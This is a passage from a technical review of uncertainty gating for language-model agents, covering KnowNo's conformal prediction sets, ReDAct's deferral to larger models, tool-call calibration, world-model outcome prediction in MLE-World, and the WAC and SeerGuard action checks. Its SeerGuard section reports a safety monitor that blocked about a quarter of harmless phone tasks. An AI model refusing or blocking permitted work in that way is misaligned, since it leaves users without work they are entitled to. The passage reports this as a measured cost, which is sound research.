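Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into sets with a known error rate. The designer first chooses an acceptable failure rate ε, then collects N example scenarios and labels the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. Let f(y) be the score of option y. For each example the software computes how far the model was from full confidence in the correct option:

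κ = 1 − f(correct option)

It then sorts these N values and takes the one at position k, counting from the smallest:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option with

f(y) ≥ 1 − q

With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, k is 341. If the 341st value is 0.80, the set contains every option with a score of at least 0.20. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and the other options 0.15 in total, the set contains both bowls and the robot asks. If there is only a plastic bowl and its option scores 0.88, the robot proceeds.

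The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its κ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401 values. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it is, the correct option passes the cut-off. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make q larger, so the sets are bigger and the robot asks more often.

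The set contains the correct option in at least 85% of scenarios, and asking for help makes the same figure apply to task success. When the set contains the correct option, the robot can safely act if that is the only option, and if there are several, a person who knows what they wanted can choose the correct one. The robot therefore fails only when the set leaves out the correct option. If the robot picked the highest-scoring option from a set of three instead of asking, the 85% would no longer apply to task success.

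#### What the guarantee covers and assumes

The guarantee applies to the average success rate over many scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding on nearly every clear instruction and failing on many ambiguous ones. In its basic form, the guarantee also averages over all the sets of 400 examples that the designer might have collected. Ren and colleagues therefore used a slightly stricter ε, chosen so that 99% of such sets would give a cut-off that meets the target.

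A multi-step task breaks the assumption that scenarios are independent draws, because each action affects the next situation. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It takes the lowest score that the correct option received at any step of each example task and computes the cut-off from those minimums. If the correct option's lowest score in a new task passes the cut-off, its scores at the other steps do too, so one cut-off covers the whole task. The minimum of many scores tends to be lower than the minimum of a few, so longer tasks should need a lower cut-off, and the robot will ask more often.

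The guarantee also assumes that future scenarios resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, the text describes the scene fully and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. The last assumption mattered in a test in an office kitchen, where a mobile robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed the task in only 76%.

Two further tests show how often the model must ask for help to meet the guarantee. In the first, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had seen. The target was 75%.

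| Method, 50 trials each | Correct plan | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top-scoring option | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Add options until their scores reach a fixed total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 76% | 58% | 92% |

KnowNo reached its target with fewer requests for help than the rival method, which Ren and colleagues had tuned to produce the same number of correct plans. But it still requested help in most trials. In the kitchen, replacing the original model, PaLM 2-L, with GPT-3.5 raised the share of trials with a request from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

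The second test, on simulated block-and-bowl tasks, included a method close to action disagreement. It asked the model the multiple-choice question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time, and scored each option by how often the model chose its letter. This method performed well at moderate success targets, but in some scenarios the model never chose the correct option. That option then scored zero, and asking for help more often could not raise the success rate further. A score read from the model's probabilities avoids this because it is almost never zero.

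Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests for help by changing the model. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes a planning model to raise the probability of the correct action, as is usual. When the correct action is already in the prediction set, the training also penalises the model if the strongest rival is in the set too. The cut-off depends on the model, so the software recalculates it at intervals during training. After training, the designer calibrates the model as in KnowNo, which keeps the guarantee. On instruction-following tasks in a simulated grid world, Wang and colleagues report smaller sets and fewer requests for help than with ordinary training or an earlier conformal training method.

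### ReDAct: hand single steps to a larger model

A person isn't always available, and scoring every option takes a lot of computation when there are many. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model instead of a person. A small, cheap model runs the agent by default. At each step it writes its reasoning in one call and chooses a command from a list of available ones in a second call. The software scores the uncertainty of the second call. If the score is above the threshold, the larger model reasons about the situation from scratch, and the software executes its action without further checks. The small model takes over again at the next step.

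#### Which score finds the bad steps

Piatrashyn and colleagues tested candidate scores on single steps, which the studies of whole runs had not done. They ran the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. GPT-5.2 judged 1,555 of the resulting 2,411 steps correct and 856 incorrect, with instructions to accept reasonable exploration and reject loops and pointless repetition. The table gives the AUROC of some of the 15 scores for separating correct steps from incorrect ones.

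| Score for the action | Needs repeated samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | no | 0.710 |
| Sequence probability | no | 0.704 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.684 |
| Semantic density | yes | 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | yes | 0.665 |
| Number of distinct meanings | yes | 0.545 |

Sequence probability adds up how improbable the model found each token of the command it wrote, and perplexity averages the same quantities. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens at each point, averaged over the command. All three come from the call the agent already makes.

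Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled actions after grouping them by meaning, was higher at an incorrect step than at a correct one about two times in three. This is direct evidence that disagreement at a step helps identify mistakes at that step. It is also evidence that a designer with access to word probabilities may not need the extra samples.

The test is limited evidence about action disagreement for three reasons. The prompt for the command already contains the model's finished reasoning, so semantic entropy might do better if every sample included fresh reasoning. Sampled actions can also differ harmlessly in household searches, since an agent looking for an egg can reasonably open any of several cabinets. The labels come from another language model and mostly identify wasted moves, so they don't show whether any score would separate harmful actions from harmless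 ones.

The scores were less useful when computed on the reasoning passage instead of the command (AUROC between 0.596 and 0.682), so ReDAct uses only the scores for the command.

#### A threshold that fixes the number of calls

The designer chooses a target for the average number of calls to the larger model per episode (one attempt at a task), which was five in the experiments. The software runs the small model alone on 100 calibration episodes and picks as the threshold the observed uncertainty score that would have produced an average closest to five calls. These episodes averaged 24 steps, so five calls correspond to the most uncertain 21% of steps.

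This procedure needs no labels, whereas UALA's quantile needs questions with known answers and KnowNo's guarantee needs the correct option for every example. But its call budget controls only how much help the agent gets, while the quantile sets how often the gate interrupts a correct answer and the guarantee limits how often the task fails. The same budget may therefore give the agent more help than it needs on easy tasks and too little on hard ones.

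#### Success and cost

The main test covered 400 ALFWorld episodes of at most 50 steps.

| Method | Success | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| GPT-5.2 at randomly chosen steps | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| GPT-5.2 when perplexity is high | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

The combined system succeeded at least as often as GPT-5.2 alone, with about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2 and at about a third of the price. The result was similar with Qwen3-480B as the larger model. Gating by perplexity had a 79.0% success rate and cost $15.39, while Qwen3-480B alone had a 79.3% success rate and cost $52.44.

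Random deferral made almost the same number of calls to GPT-5.2 and already raised success by 8.7 points. Choosing the steps by perplexity added another 3.8 points, which is the part of the gain that could be due to the uncertainty score. The reported standard deviations of these success rates are between one and three points, so the extra gain is not much larger than the noise. But the gated system also did better than random deferral with Qwen3-480B, by 3.0 points, which makes a real effect more likely.

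The result was weaker on MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal square. Over 200 episodes, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 85.5% alone, 93.0% when it deferred to GPT-5.2 at random and 95.0% when it deferred based on perplexity. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 99.0%, so deferral recovered most of the larger model's advantage. Perplexity gating succeeded in four more episodes than random deferral and used fewer calls (697, compared with 892).

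The savings also depend on the price of the small model. Llama 3.3 70B cost $29.24 on ALFWorld without any deferral, three times as much as Qwen3-80B, so deferring to GPT-5.2 raised the total by only 5%, to $30.76.

Perplexity gave the best success rates overall but ranked only third on the judged steps. The differences are small, so the order may be due to chance. It may also be that finding a bad step is different from finding a step where a better model would change the outcome.

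#### How deferral changes the later scores

The threshold comes from episodes in which the small model made every decision. Once the larger model takes over some steps, the small model continues from situations it would not have reached alone, and its scores there are distributed differently. Suppose the small model usually gets lost at step 10 and stays uncertain. If the larger model corrects it at step 10, the later uncertain steps that the calibration counted never occur, and the agent calls the larger model less often than planned.

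On ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B called GPT-5.2 about 3.6 times per episode instead of the intended five. Random deferral, which ignores the scores, called it 3.7 times. Random deferral had a fixed chance of making a call at each step, so its shortfall must come from shorter episodes, which probably also explain most of the gated system's shortfall. Piatrashyn and colleagues consider the discrepancy mild and suggest calibrating in a trial run with deferral switched on, adjusting the threshold until the average number of calls matches the target.

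KnowNo avoids this problem by assuming a person who always answers correctly. Its calibration tasks follow the correct action at every step, and the robot does too as long as the prediction sets contain the correct option. ReDAct has no such guarantee, because it executes the larger model's action even when that action is wrong.

#### Why the calls come late

On ALFWorld, the gated system called the larger model much more often at late steps than at early ones, while random deferral spread its calls evenly. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to failing runs, in which the small model makes a poor choice, moves further along a bad path and becomes more uncertain with each step until its score passes the threshold. Successful episodes also end early, so most of the episodes still running at step 40 are going badly.

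Deferring this late leaves fewer steps in which to change the result, and it costs more because the prompt contains the whole history, which grows with every step. Calls to GPT-5.2 averaged about 2,900 input tokens under the perplexity gate and about 2,200 under random deferral, which is why the gated system cost $2.10 more despite making 40 fewer calls.

The number of calls also varied widely between episodes. When the gate used sequence probability, the average was 3.6 calls per episode with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a minority of episodes must have used a large share of the calls. If those episodes were going to fail even with the extra calls, the money spent on them was wasted. A designer could limit the calls in any one episode or lower the threshold for early steps, but Piatrashyn and colleagues tested neither.

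The timing of calls depends on the task. On MiniGrid with Qwen3-80B, calls came in two waves, one early and one late. The researchers attribute the early wave to unfavourable starting positions, which made the small model uncertain immediately. Calls were spread more evenly with Llama 4 Maverick, which was much weaker at this game, and the researchers suggest it was too poor at the task for its confidence to be very informative.

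### Confidence in the call and confidence in the answer

An agent with a tool judges whether to call it and whether to trust the final answer, and a gate might use both judgements. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that judgements with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues report that confidence in the two judgements can be miscalibrated in different directions, in which case no single correction can fix both. For example, an agent might be too sure that it can answer without a search, but not sure enough of the answer that a search gives it. The mistakes also have different consequences, since an unnecessary call wastes money or brings in misleading text, while a missing call may lead to an invented answer. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the two confidence scores separately and giving each its own threshold.

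The evidence for this finding is indirect. Lin and colleagues attribute it to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which measured only confidence in the final answer and found that whether it rose or fell depended on the type of tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for its answers and a confidence rating in three set-ups: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on using one. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. A well-calibrated model would have low confidence on these questions.

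| Questions and tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 mathematics, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

In an experiment with one small model, search made it more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy and leave the model too confident, whereas a program returns a definite result that can expose a mistake. Even with code, the model's average confidence in wrong answers stayed near 0.9, so the improvement is small in practice.

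In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B-Thinking more overconfident when choosing whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or admit that the request is impossible. Training on this choice raised the model's accuracy on the When2Call benchmark from 69.4% to 72.5%, but it also raised the share of cases with a wrong decision and low uncertainty, measured by perplexity, from 34.5% to 70.2%.

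The same training cut the rate of hallucinated tool calls from 41.5% to 5.7% but raised the rate of false direct answers from 17.1% to 24.8%. A gate on perplexity would miss many of these new mistakes, because the model was no longer uncertain when it made them. When Zhou and colleagues added a reward for being less certain of wrong decisions than of right ones, accuracy rose to 80.8% and false direct answers fell to 5.1%, but hallucinated calls went back up to 17.8%.

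Neither experiment measured both confidences in the same agent, so the claim that they diverge within one system still needs a direct test. However, the results give a reason to doubt UALA's use of one threshold before and after a search. If a search makes wrong answers look more certain, a threshold that suits answers from memory will accept too many wrong answers afterwards. That would fit with UALA's second check catching only 5% of the remaining HotpotQA mistakes. A designer could test this by calibrating the second threshold on answers the agent reached after searching.

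## Disagreement among sampled predictions of one action's outcome

UALA, KnowNo and ReDAct respond to uncertainty about an answer or a choice. An agent may be certain which action to take but uncertain about its outcome. To measure uncertainty about the outcome, the software samples M predictions from the world model for the action the agent is about to execute, groups them by the changes they predict, and gates on their spread, as it would with sampled actions.

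Suppose a travel agent program proposes to cancel a flight. Of ten predictions, seven describe a full refund, two a voucher and one a rejected cancellation. The entropy is 0.80 and the margin 0.5. If the designer groups the predictions only by whether the booking still exists, the split is nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.33. The score therefore depends on which differences between outcomes matter for the task.

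### What counts as the same outcome

Sampled predictions are easier to group when they describe only what an action changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes world models that predict the complete next state from those that predict only the change. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, but a typical action alters only a few of its elements. Ten predictions of the complete page could therefore differ in many places unrelated to the action. The survey reports that descriptions of the change work about as well as page code for scoring candidate actions over short horizons, but that their quality falls fastest when the agent plans further ahead.

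For some world models in the survey, a language model writes code that imitates the environment, and the code computes each next state. Such a program normally returns the same result for a given state and action, so ten runs agree even if the code is wrong. To get a meaningful measure of disagreement, the designer would have to have the model write several programs and compare their results.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted program output with real output and counts the two as matching if both would lead a programmer to the same repair. Two crashes match only if they have the same failure mechanism, object and constraint. An error about a missing column "age" doesn't match one about a missing column "target", although both belong to the same class of error. Two errors reporting that a model received the wrong number of input features match even if the numbers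 differ. Two successful runs match if their main validation results are within 15% of each other.

A language model applied this rule and agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 test cases. Ko and colleagues used the rule only to mark predictions right or wrong, but a designer could also use it to group repeated predictions. It would separate outcomes that call for different next steps and ignore differences in wording.

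### Keeping the most common prediction

RAP (Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a planning method that repeatedly predicts outcomes with a language model. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible states and actions, tries out paths through it and uses the results to update its estimates of earlier choices. The language model proposes the actions and also serves as the world model, predicting the states they lead to. According to *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025), RAP queries the world model several times for each action and continues planning from the most frequent outcome.

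The share of samples that predict the most common outcome can serve as a confidence score for the predicted state, and a planner can favour steps where that share is high. If the planner keeps only the most common outcome, a 6-4 split and a 10-0 split lead to the same plan.

Planning with only the most frequent predicted outcome can lead to worse choices, as an investment example from Deng and colleagues shows. Stock A always returns a profit of 0.9, while stock B returns 1 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise. A planner that considers only B's most frequent outcome, a profit of 1, prefers B, although B returns 0.6 on average. The error compounds over several steps. If each action in a five-step plan succeeds 80% of the time, the most frequent prediction is success at every step, but the whole plan works only 33% of the time. Deng and colleagues tested several planning methods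 on a block-stacking task and found that success dropped sharply when each action had a 20% chance of failing.

PlanU lets one action lead to several next states in its search tree, and it stores the distribution of returns that followed each action as a set of quantiles instead of a single average. It gets the next states by acting in the environment during the search, so it needs a simulator or another setting where failed attempts do no harm. It can therefore help an agent plan when outcomes depend on chance, but the agent couldn't use it as a check before a real cancellation.

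### Why predictions of the same action disagree

Predictions can differ because the world model lacks information about how the environment works or about its current state, or because the outcome is random. Suppose the travel agent's predictions split evenly between a refund and no refund. The model may lack information about the airline's refund rules. It may have learned that only flexible fares are refundable but have no record of which fare the customer bought. Or the airline may decide such cases unpredictably. The entropy is 0.69 in all three situations.

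A standard identity from information theory separates the three parts. Let x be the full present state, including what the agent cannot see, and θ the rules of the environment:

H(o | s, a) = I(o; x | s, a) + I(o; θ | x, s, a) + H(o | x, θ, s, a)

The first term on the right is how much the uncertainty would fall, on average, if the agent learned the hidden state. The next is how much further it would fall if the agent also learned the rules. The last is the uncertainty that would remain because of real chance. Outcome disagreement estimates only the total on the left, and does so imperfectly, because the identity describes a reasoner with consistent beliefs and samples from a language model may not behave like one. A model that has firmly learned a wrong rule will make the same wrong prediction every time.

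#### Separating ignorance of the rules

Reinforcement-learning researchers have an older way to separate ignorance of an environment's rules from chance. They train several models of the environment on the same records, starting from different random values, and compare the models' predictions for the same state and action. Where records are plentiful, the predictions agree even about a coin toss, because each model assigns even odds. Where records are sparse, the predictions tend to diverge. A planner can use this divergence as a reason to avoid the action, or to try it and collect data the models lack.

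Disagreement among repeated samples from one language model doesn't distinguish randomness in the outcome from gaps in what the model has learned. A model that has learned the odds of a coin toss will still predict heads half the time and tails the other half, so its samples disagree as much as those of a model that is guessing. To copy the older ensemble method, a designer would need to compare the probabilities predicted by several world models instead of single samples.

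PlanU uses a cheaper test of familiarity. One small neural network has fixed random weights, and another learns to imitate its output on states the agent has already visited. The imitation tends to be poor on unfamiliar states, so the size of the error is a measure of novelty. PlanU adds this measure to an action's expected return when it decides which branch to explore:

UCC(s, a) = ψ[Z(s, a)] + c₁ × r(s) / N(s, a)

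Here Z is the stored range of returns, ψ turns it into one number (by default the average), r is the novelty, N is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c₁ sets the weight of exploration. PlanU converts each state's description to a vector and treats states with similar vectors as one, so that different wordings of the same state aren't counted as new.

#### Separating ignorance of the present state

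Two situations can look identical to an agent but lead to different results because of something it cannot see, and Deng and colleagues note that this makes even a deterministic environment behave as if it were random. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, argue that simulating futures is a poor way to discover such hidden facts. In their example, a driver wants to change lanes without having checked the blind spot. A world model might simulate several safe lane changes, and the driver would then hit a car that was already there.

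Their reasons are that variation across simulated futures mixes doubt about the present with randomness in what happens next, and that it may take many samples to reveal an unlikely but important state. If there is a 2% chance of a car in the blind spot, ten simulations will all miss it about 82% of the time, and it would take about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Kumar and colleagues instead let the agent directly query the world model's belief about the current state. In ALFWorld, a household text game, this belief assigns a probability to each container that might hold an object. Suppose an egg is equally likely to be in any of five containers, including the fridge. If the agent opens the fridge and finds no egg, the software sets the fridge's probability to zero and raises the other four to 25% each.

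Before that search, the prediction for opening the fridge has a 20% chance of showing the egg, so its outcome entropy is 0.50, while the entropy of the egg's location is 1.61. Outcome disagreement for a single action therefore reflects only the part of the uncertainty about the present state that the action would reveal. This uncertainty also explains a result from Gao and colleagues' household game, where the world model was usually wrong about observations that revealed unseen objects and almost always right about the rest.

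The researchers tested three language models with two agent designs on three text games. Agents with access to the belief and a check on whether each proposed action was valid did better than the basic agent in every combination. In a separate test on two of the games, the belief did consistently better than a plain memory of what the agent had already seen. In another test, they made some locations much more likely than others. Agents that received only a list of possible locations eventually did about as well as agents that also received the probabilities, but those with the probabilities succeeded in fewer steps.

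These results show that accurate beliefs help, but Kumar and colleagues wrote the beliefs by hand for each game. The ALFWorld belief includes the game's rules about where an object can start, so part of the benefit comes from knowing how the environment works. In one case, the egg was in the garbage can, and the agent without the belief used up its steps searching places where the game never puts eggs. The experiment also didn't compare the belief with a spread of simulated futures, because the simulation only checked whether an action was valid. The argument that sampling futures is an inferior substitute is therefore based on reasoning rather than measurement.

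### MLE-World: one probability in place of repeated predictions

Direct evidence for gating on outcome disagreement is scarce. RAP samples repeated predictions, but Deng and colleagues describe it as using them to settle on a next state. MLE-World gates on predicted outcomes and tests that gate thoroughly, but its score is the probability of a single token, not the spread across samples. Ko and colleagues report no comparison of these two signals. These studies therefore include no test of outcome disagreement comparable to Piatrashyn and colleagues' single-step test of action disagreement.

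The agents in MLE-World write and run programs that train machine-learning models, then revise the code based on the output. Each run can take minutes or hours, which limits how many ideas an agent can test. The agents work within AIDE, a system that drafts new programs, debugs broken ones and improves working ones. MLE-World predicts what a program will print, so the agent can compare several candidates and run only some.

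#### What the model predicts

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 497,056 records of programs and their real output. The programs came from 17 tasks in MLE-bench Lite, a benchmark based on Kaggle machine-learning competitions. About 41% of the runs finished cleanly, 52% crashed and 7% timed out or stopped early. The researchers kept the failures because an agent needs accurate predictions most when its code is broken.

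The input is the program, the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. The model predicts the class of error (or "no error"), the terminal output, the validation score and whether the program will save a valid submission file. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 1,700 new programs. The two larger models received the same prompt but no training on these records, and the last row gives the accuracy of copying the record of the most similar training program.

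| Method | Terminal output | Error class | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 17.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Copy the nearest program | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |

MLE-World also used 13 to 1,061 times less GPU time than the two larger models. But the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs. On three tasks outside the training data, MLE-World's accuracy for terminal output dropped to 53.3%, still above DeepSeek's 42.1%, while its accuracy for the error class was slightly lower than DeepSeek's (60.3% against 63.7%).

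The mistakes fit the three sources of doubt. MLE-World identified the class of every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but its predicted terminal output matched the real output for only 46% of timeouts and interruptions. Ko and colleagues explain that MLE-World has to estimate running time from data and model size, so this doubt comes from knowing only partly how the environment behaves. Chance also contributes. When they cleaned the records, they found that the same program sometimes timed out in one run and finished in another, and they kept one record for each outcome.

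#### How the confidence score relates to disagreement

Ko and colleagues gave each of the 82 possible outcome classes its own token, and the model writes this token first. Its confidence is the probability of the most likely class:

p_max(x) = max p(c | x)

The uncertainty is u = 1 − p_max, where p_max is the highest probability the model gives to any class. If the model gives 0.90 to "no error", 0.06 to a value error and 0.04 to all other classes combined, then p_max is 0.90 and u is 0.10.

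This score is closely related to outcome disagreement. If the software drew many predictions and grouped them only by error class, the share of the largest group would approach p_max. p_max is also more exact than an estimate from a small sample, which can miss unlikely classes.

The score does not measure disagreement within a class. Predictions of a value error in two different columns belong to one class, as do clean runs with accuracies of 0.71 and 0.93. MLE-World predicted the error class correctly for 86.4% of programs but the terminal output for only 77.9%, so for at least 8.5% of programs it had the right class but the wrong terminal output. Repeated predictions, grouped by the repair rule, might expose some of these cases. Ko and colleagues found that accuracy on the validation score and the terminal output rose with p_max, so confidence in the class carries some information about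 the details.

#### Separate thresholds for success and failure

At each step the agent writes four candidate programs, and MLE-World predicts the outcome of each one. After the agent selects a program, the gate runs it if p_max is below a threshold. Otherwise the agent continues with the predicted output in place of a real result.

The threshold depends on the predicted outcome because running times differ. Programs predicted to fail usually crash within seconds (median 3 seconds), and running them gives the exact error message. Programs predicted to succeed have a median running time of 115 seconds. Regardless of the gate, the agent always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, since only a verified program can become the final submission, and never runs one predicted to time out.

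Ko and colleagues estimated the effect of different thresholds on the 1,700 test programs. If a skipped program would have succeeded, they counted the prediction as wrong when its score was more than 5% off. If the program would have failed, they counted the prediction as wrong when it gave the wrong error or cause.

| Predicted outcome | Threshold on p_max | Errors among skipped runs | Running time skipped |
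|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 15.5% | 67.7% |
| Success | 0.50 | 17.8% | 99.6% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 15.0% | 55.9% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 19.9% | 87.7% |

The threshold for predicted successes was 0.50 in all five versions of the agent. At that setting the gate skips almost all the running time of predicted successes, so the confidence score hardly distinguishes between them. The rule about new bests, not the threshold, determines which of these programs run. The score matters more for predicted failures, where the threshold was 0.56 or 0.83 depending on the version.

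The evidence for these values is weak. Ko and colleagues picked them from three-hour trials with one random seed. With the same success threshold, one version reached a mean score of 47.2 at a failure threshold of 0.56 and 20.9 at 0.83. Such a large difference from such a small change is probably mostly noise.

#### Quality and running time

In the main experiment, each agent had 12 hours per task and ran every task three times. The score is the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the submission beats. The five versions use the four predictions differently. Best-of-N takes the program with the best predicted score, Sequential repeatedly revises one program using the predicted output, and Pairwise has a language model compare programs two at a time. Fusion combines the four into a new program, and UCB adds an exploration bonus.

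| Version | Score, no gate | Score, gate | Hours of real runs, no gate | Hours of real runs, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE without MLE-World | 45.4 | – | 9.94 | – |
| Sequential | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.29 | 5.68 |
| Pairwise | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.84 | 5.14 |
| Fusion | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.93 | 4.77 |
| Best-of-N | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.87 | 5.98 |
| UCB | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.90 | 6.22 |

The gate cut real running time by 30% to 40%. Four of the five scores went up and one went down, but only Fusion's gain of 4.7 points was clearly larger than its standard error of 1.3. Sequential gained 4.1 points with a standard error of 6.4. The results suggest that the gate saved several hours per task without a visible loss of quality.

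Ko and colleagues compared the confidence gate with a random gate that ran programs with a fixed probability of 50%. In eight-hour trials of Best-of-N, the two gates had almost identical scores (47.2 and 47.4), but the confidence gate used 4.49 hours of real running time and the random gate used 5.54. Ko and colleagues conclude that the savings depend on which runs the gate skips and not only on how many. The comparison is limited because they didn't match the random gate to the confidence gate's share of runs. A random gate with a probability below 50% would also have saved time, and it might have scored about as well.

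In another experiment, the researchers generated four programs for each of 153 recorded situations and ran them all to get the actual outcomes. Choosing randomly among the four gave a valid submission 26.1% of the time. Choosing randomly among only those that MLE-World predicted would work, with a fallback when there were none, raised this to 41.9%. Ranking the remaining programs by predicted score added almost nothing. MLE-World was thus useful mainly for screening out broken programs, and its confidence score covers the same kind of information.

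#### The same score as a reason to explore

The UCB version uses the uncertainty u to choose among programs as well as to gate them. It selects the program with the highest value of

v + β × u

where v is the predicted improvement over the best verified score, divided by the size of that score, and β is the weight of exploration. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.80. Program A has a predicted accuracy of 0.82 and u = 0.02, and program B has a predicted accuracy of 0.81 and u = 0.20. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035 and B scores 0.0125 + 0.100 = 0.1125, so the agent picks B. The reasoning is that the model's estimate for B is less reliable and may be too low.

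The bonus applies only to programs the model expects to finish cleanly. For these programs, u is the probability of some other outcome, usually a crash. The bonus therefore favours programs that are more likely to crash, and it works as a measure of exploration only because the score tends to be inaccurate when the class is uncertain. Ko and colleagues call it an empirical proxy.

In eight-hour trials that changed only the bonus weight β at the improvement stage, the mean score was 45.4 (standard error 2.4) at β = 1 and 38.6 (standard error 3.5) at β = 0. In three-hour trials that varied β at every stage, the mean rose from 36.5 at β = 0 to 41.7 at β = 0.5, then fell to 34.8 at β = 2. The bonus may help at moderate weights, but these differences are not much larger than the noise.

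### Simulating an action and judging the result

Web and phone agents need a different kind of check because a mistaken click rarely produces an error message. Two systems from 2026 simulate an action and then have a model judge the simulated result.

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents WAC, a web agent that samples several next actions and filters out clearly unreasonable ones. For each remaining action, a world model describes the page that would follow. A judge model answers a fixed set of questions about that description, and the software turns the answers into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the action would fail, partly complete or fully complete the task. If the best score reaches a threshold, the agent executes that action. Otherwise, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. After a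 maximum number of rounds, it executes the best action so far, even if the score is below the threshold.

WAC simulates each candidate action once per round, so it doesn't measure disagreement among predictions. The judge scores how good the predicted page looks for the task, not how reliable the prediction is. If the world model would predict success in 80% of draws and an irreversible mistake in the other 20%, the action passes the gate 80% of the time with a single draw. If the gate used five draws and blocked the action whenever one of them was bad, the action would pass 33% of the time.

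WAC's measured gains are small. On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, WAC succeeded on 24.5%, while a plain agent and WebDreamer, an earlier agent that simulates actions and always executes the best one, each succeeded on 22.7%. On the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, WAC succeeded on 16.0%, the plain agent on 12.7% and WebDreamer on 14.7%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark. In a test of the separate components on 56 tasks, sending the judge's reasons back to the agent raised success from 32.1% to 33.9%. That is one additional task, which is too few to show that the gate itself improved the agent's decisions.

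*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to check phone actions for safety. The model first screens the user's instruction and rejects openly harmful requests. Before each action, it reads the current screen and the proposed action, describes the predicted next state, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. An unsafe label ends the task. The model is Qwen3-VL-8B further trained on about 148,000 examples, including everyday phone use, general safety questions and synthetic descriptions of risky phone actions.

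SeerGuard was tested on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. The reported scores combine completion and refusal rates with different weights. The table gives the individual rates, calculated from these scores and rounded to the nearest percentage point, first without SeerGuard and then with it.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
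|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 13% → 66% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 49% → 69% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46% → 16% | 49% → 79% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |

SeerGuard cut the completion of risky tasks by about two thirds, but it also stopped GPT-5.1 and Gemini from completing about a quarter of the harmless tasks. Most of the protection came from the check on individual actions. With Qwen3-VL, the combined risk score (lower is better) fell from 0.347 to 0.141 with only this check and to 0.310 with only instruction screening.

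The outcome predictions behind the labels are only moderately accurate. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 70.2% before training and 83.2% for people. Like WAC, SeerGuard makes one prediction and assigns one label per action. An action that the model would label unsafe in four out of ten samples can therefore be labeled safe, with no sign that the decision was close.

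Repeated predictions would expose such cases, but entropy may be the wrong summary of those predictions for a safety check. Suppose nine of ten predictions have a message going to one contact and the tenth has it going to a whole group. The entropy is 0.33, which many thresholds would allow. If the ten predictions instead describe five harmless variations of the next screen, with two predictions for each, the entropy is 1.61 and the gate would stop the agent unnecessarily. The share of predictions that end in harm is 10% in the first case and zero in the second, so a designer who already has a safety judge could gate on that share instead.

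## When the two signals differ, and which response each calls for

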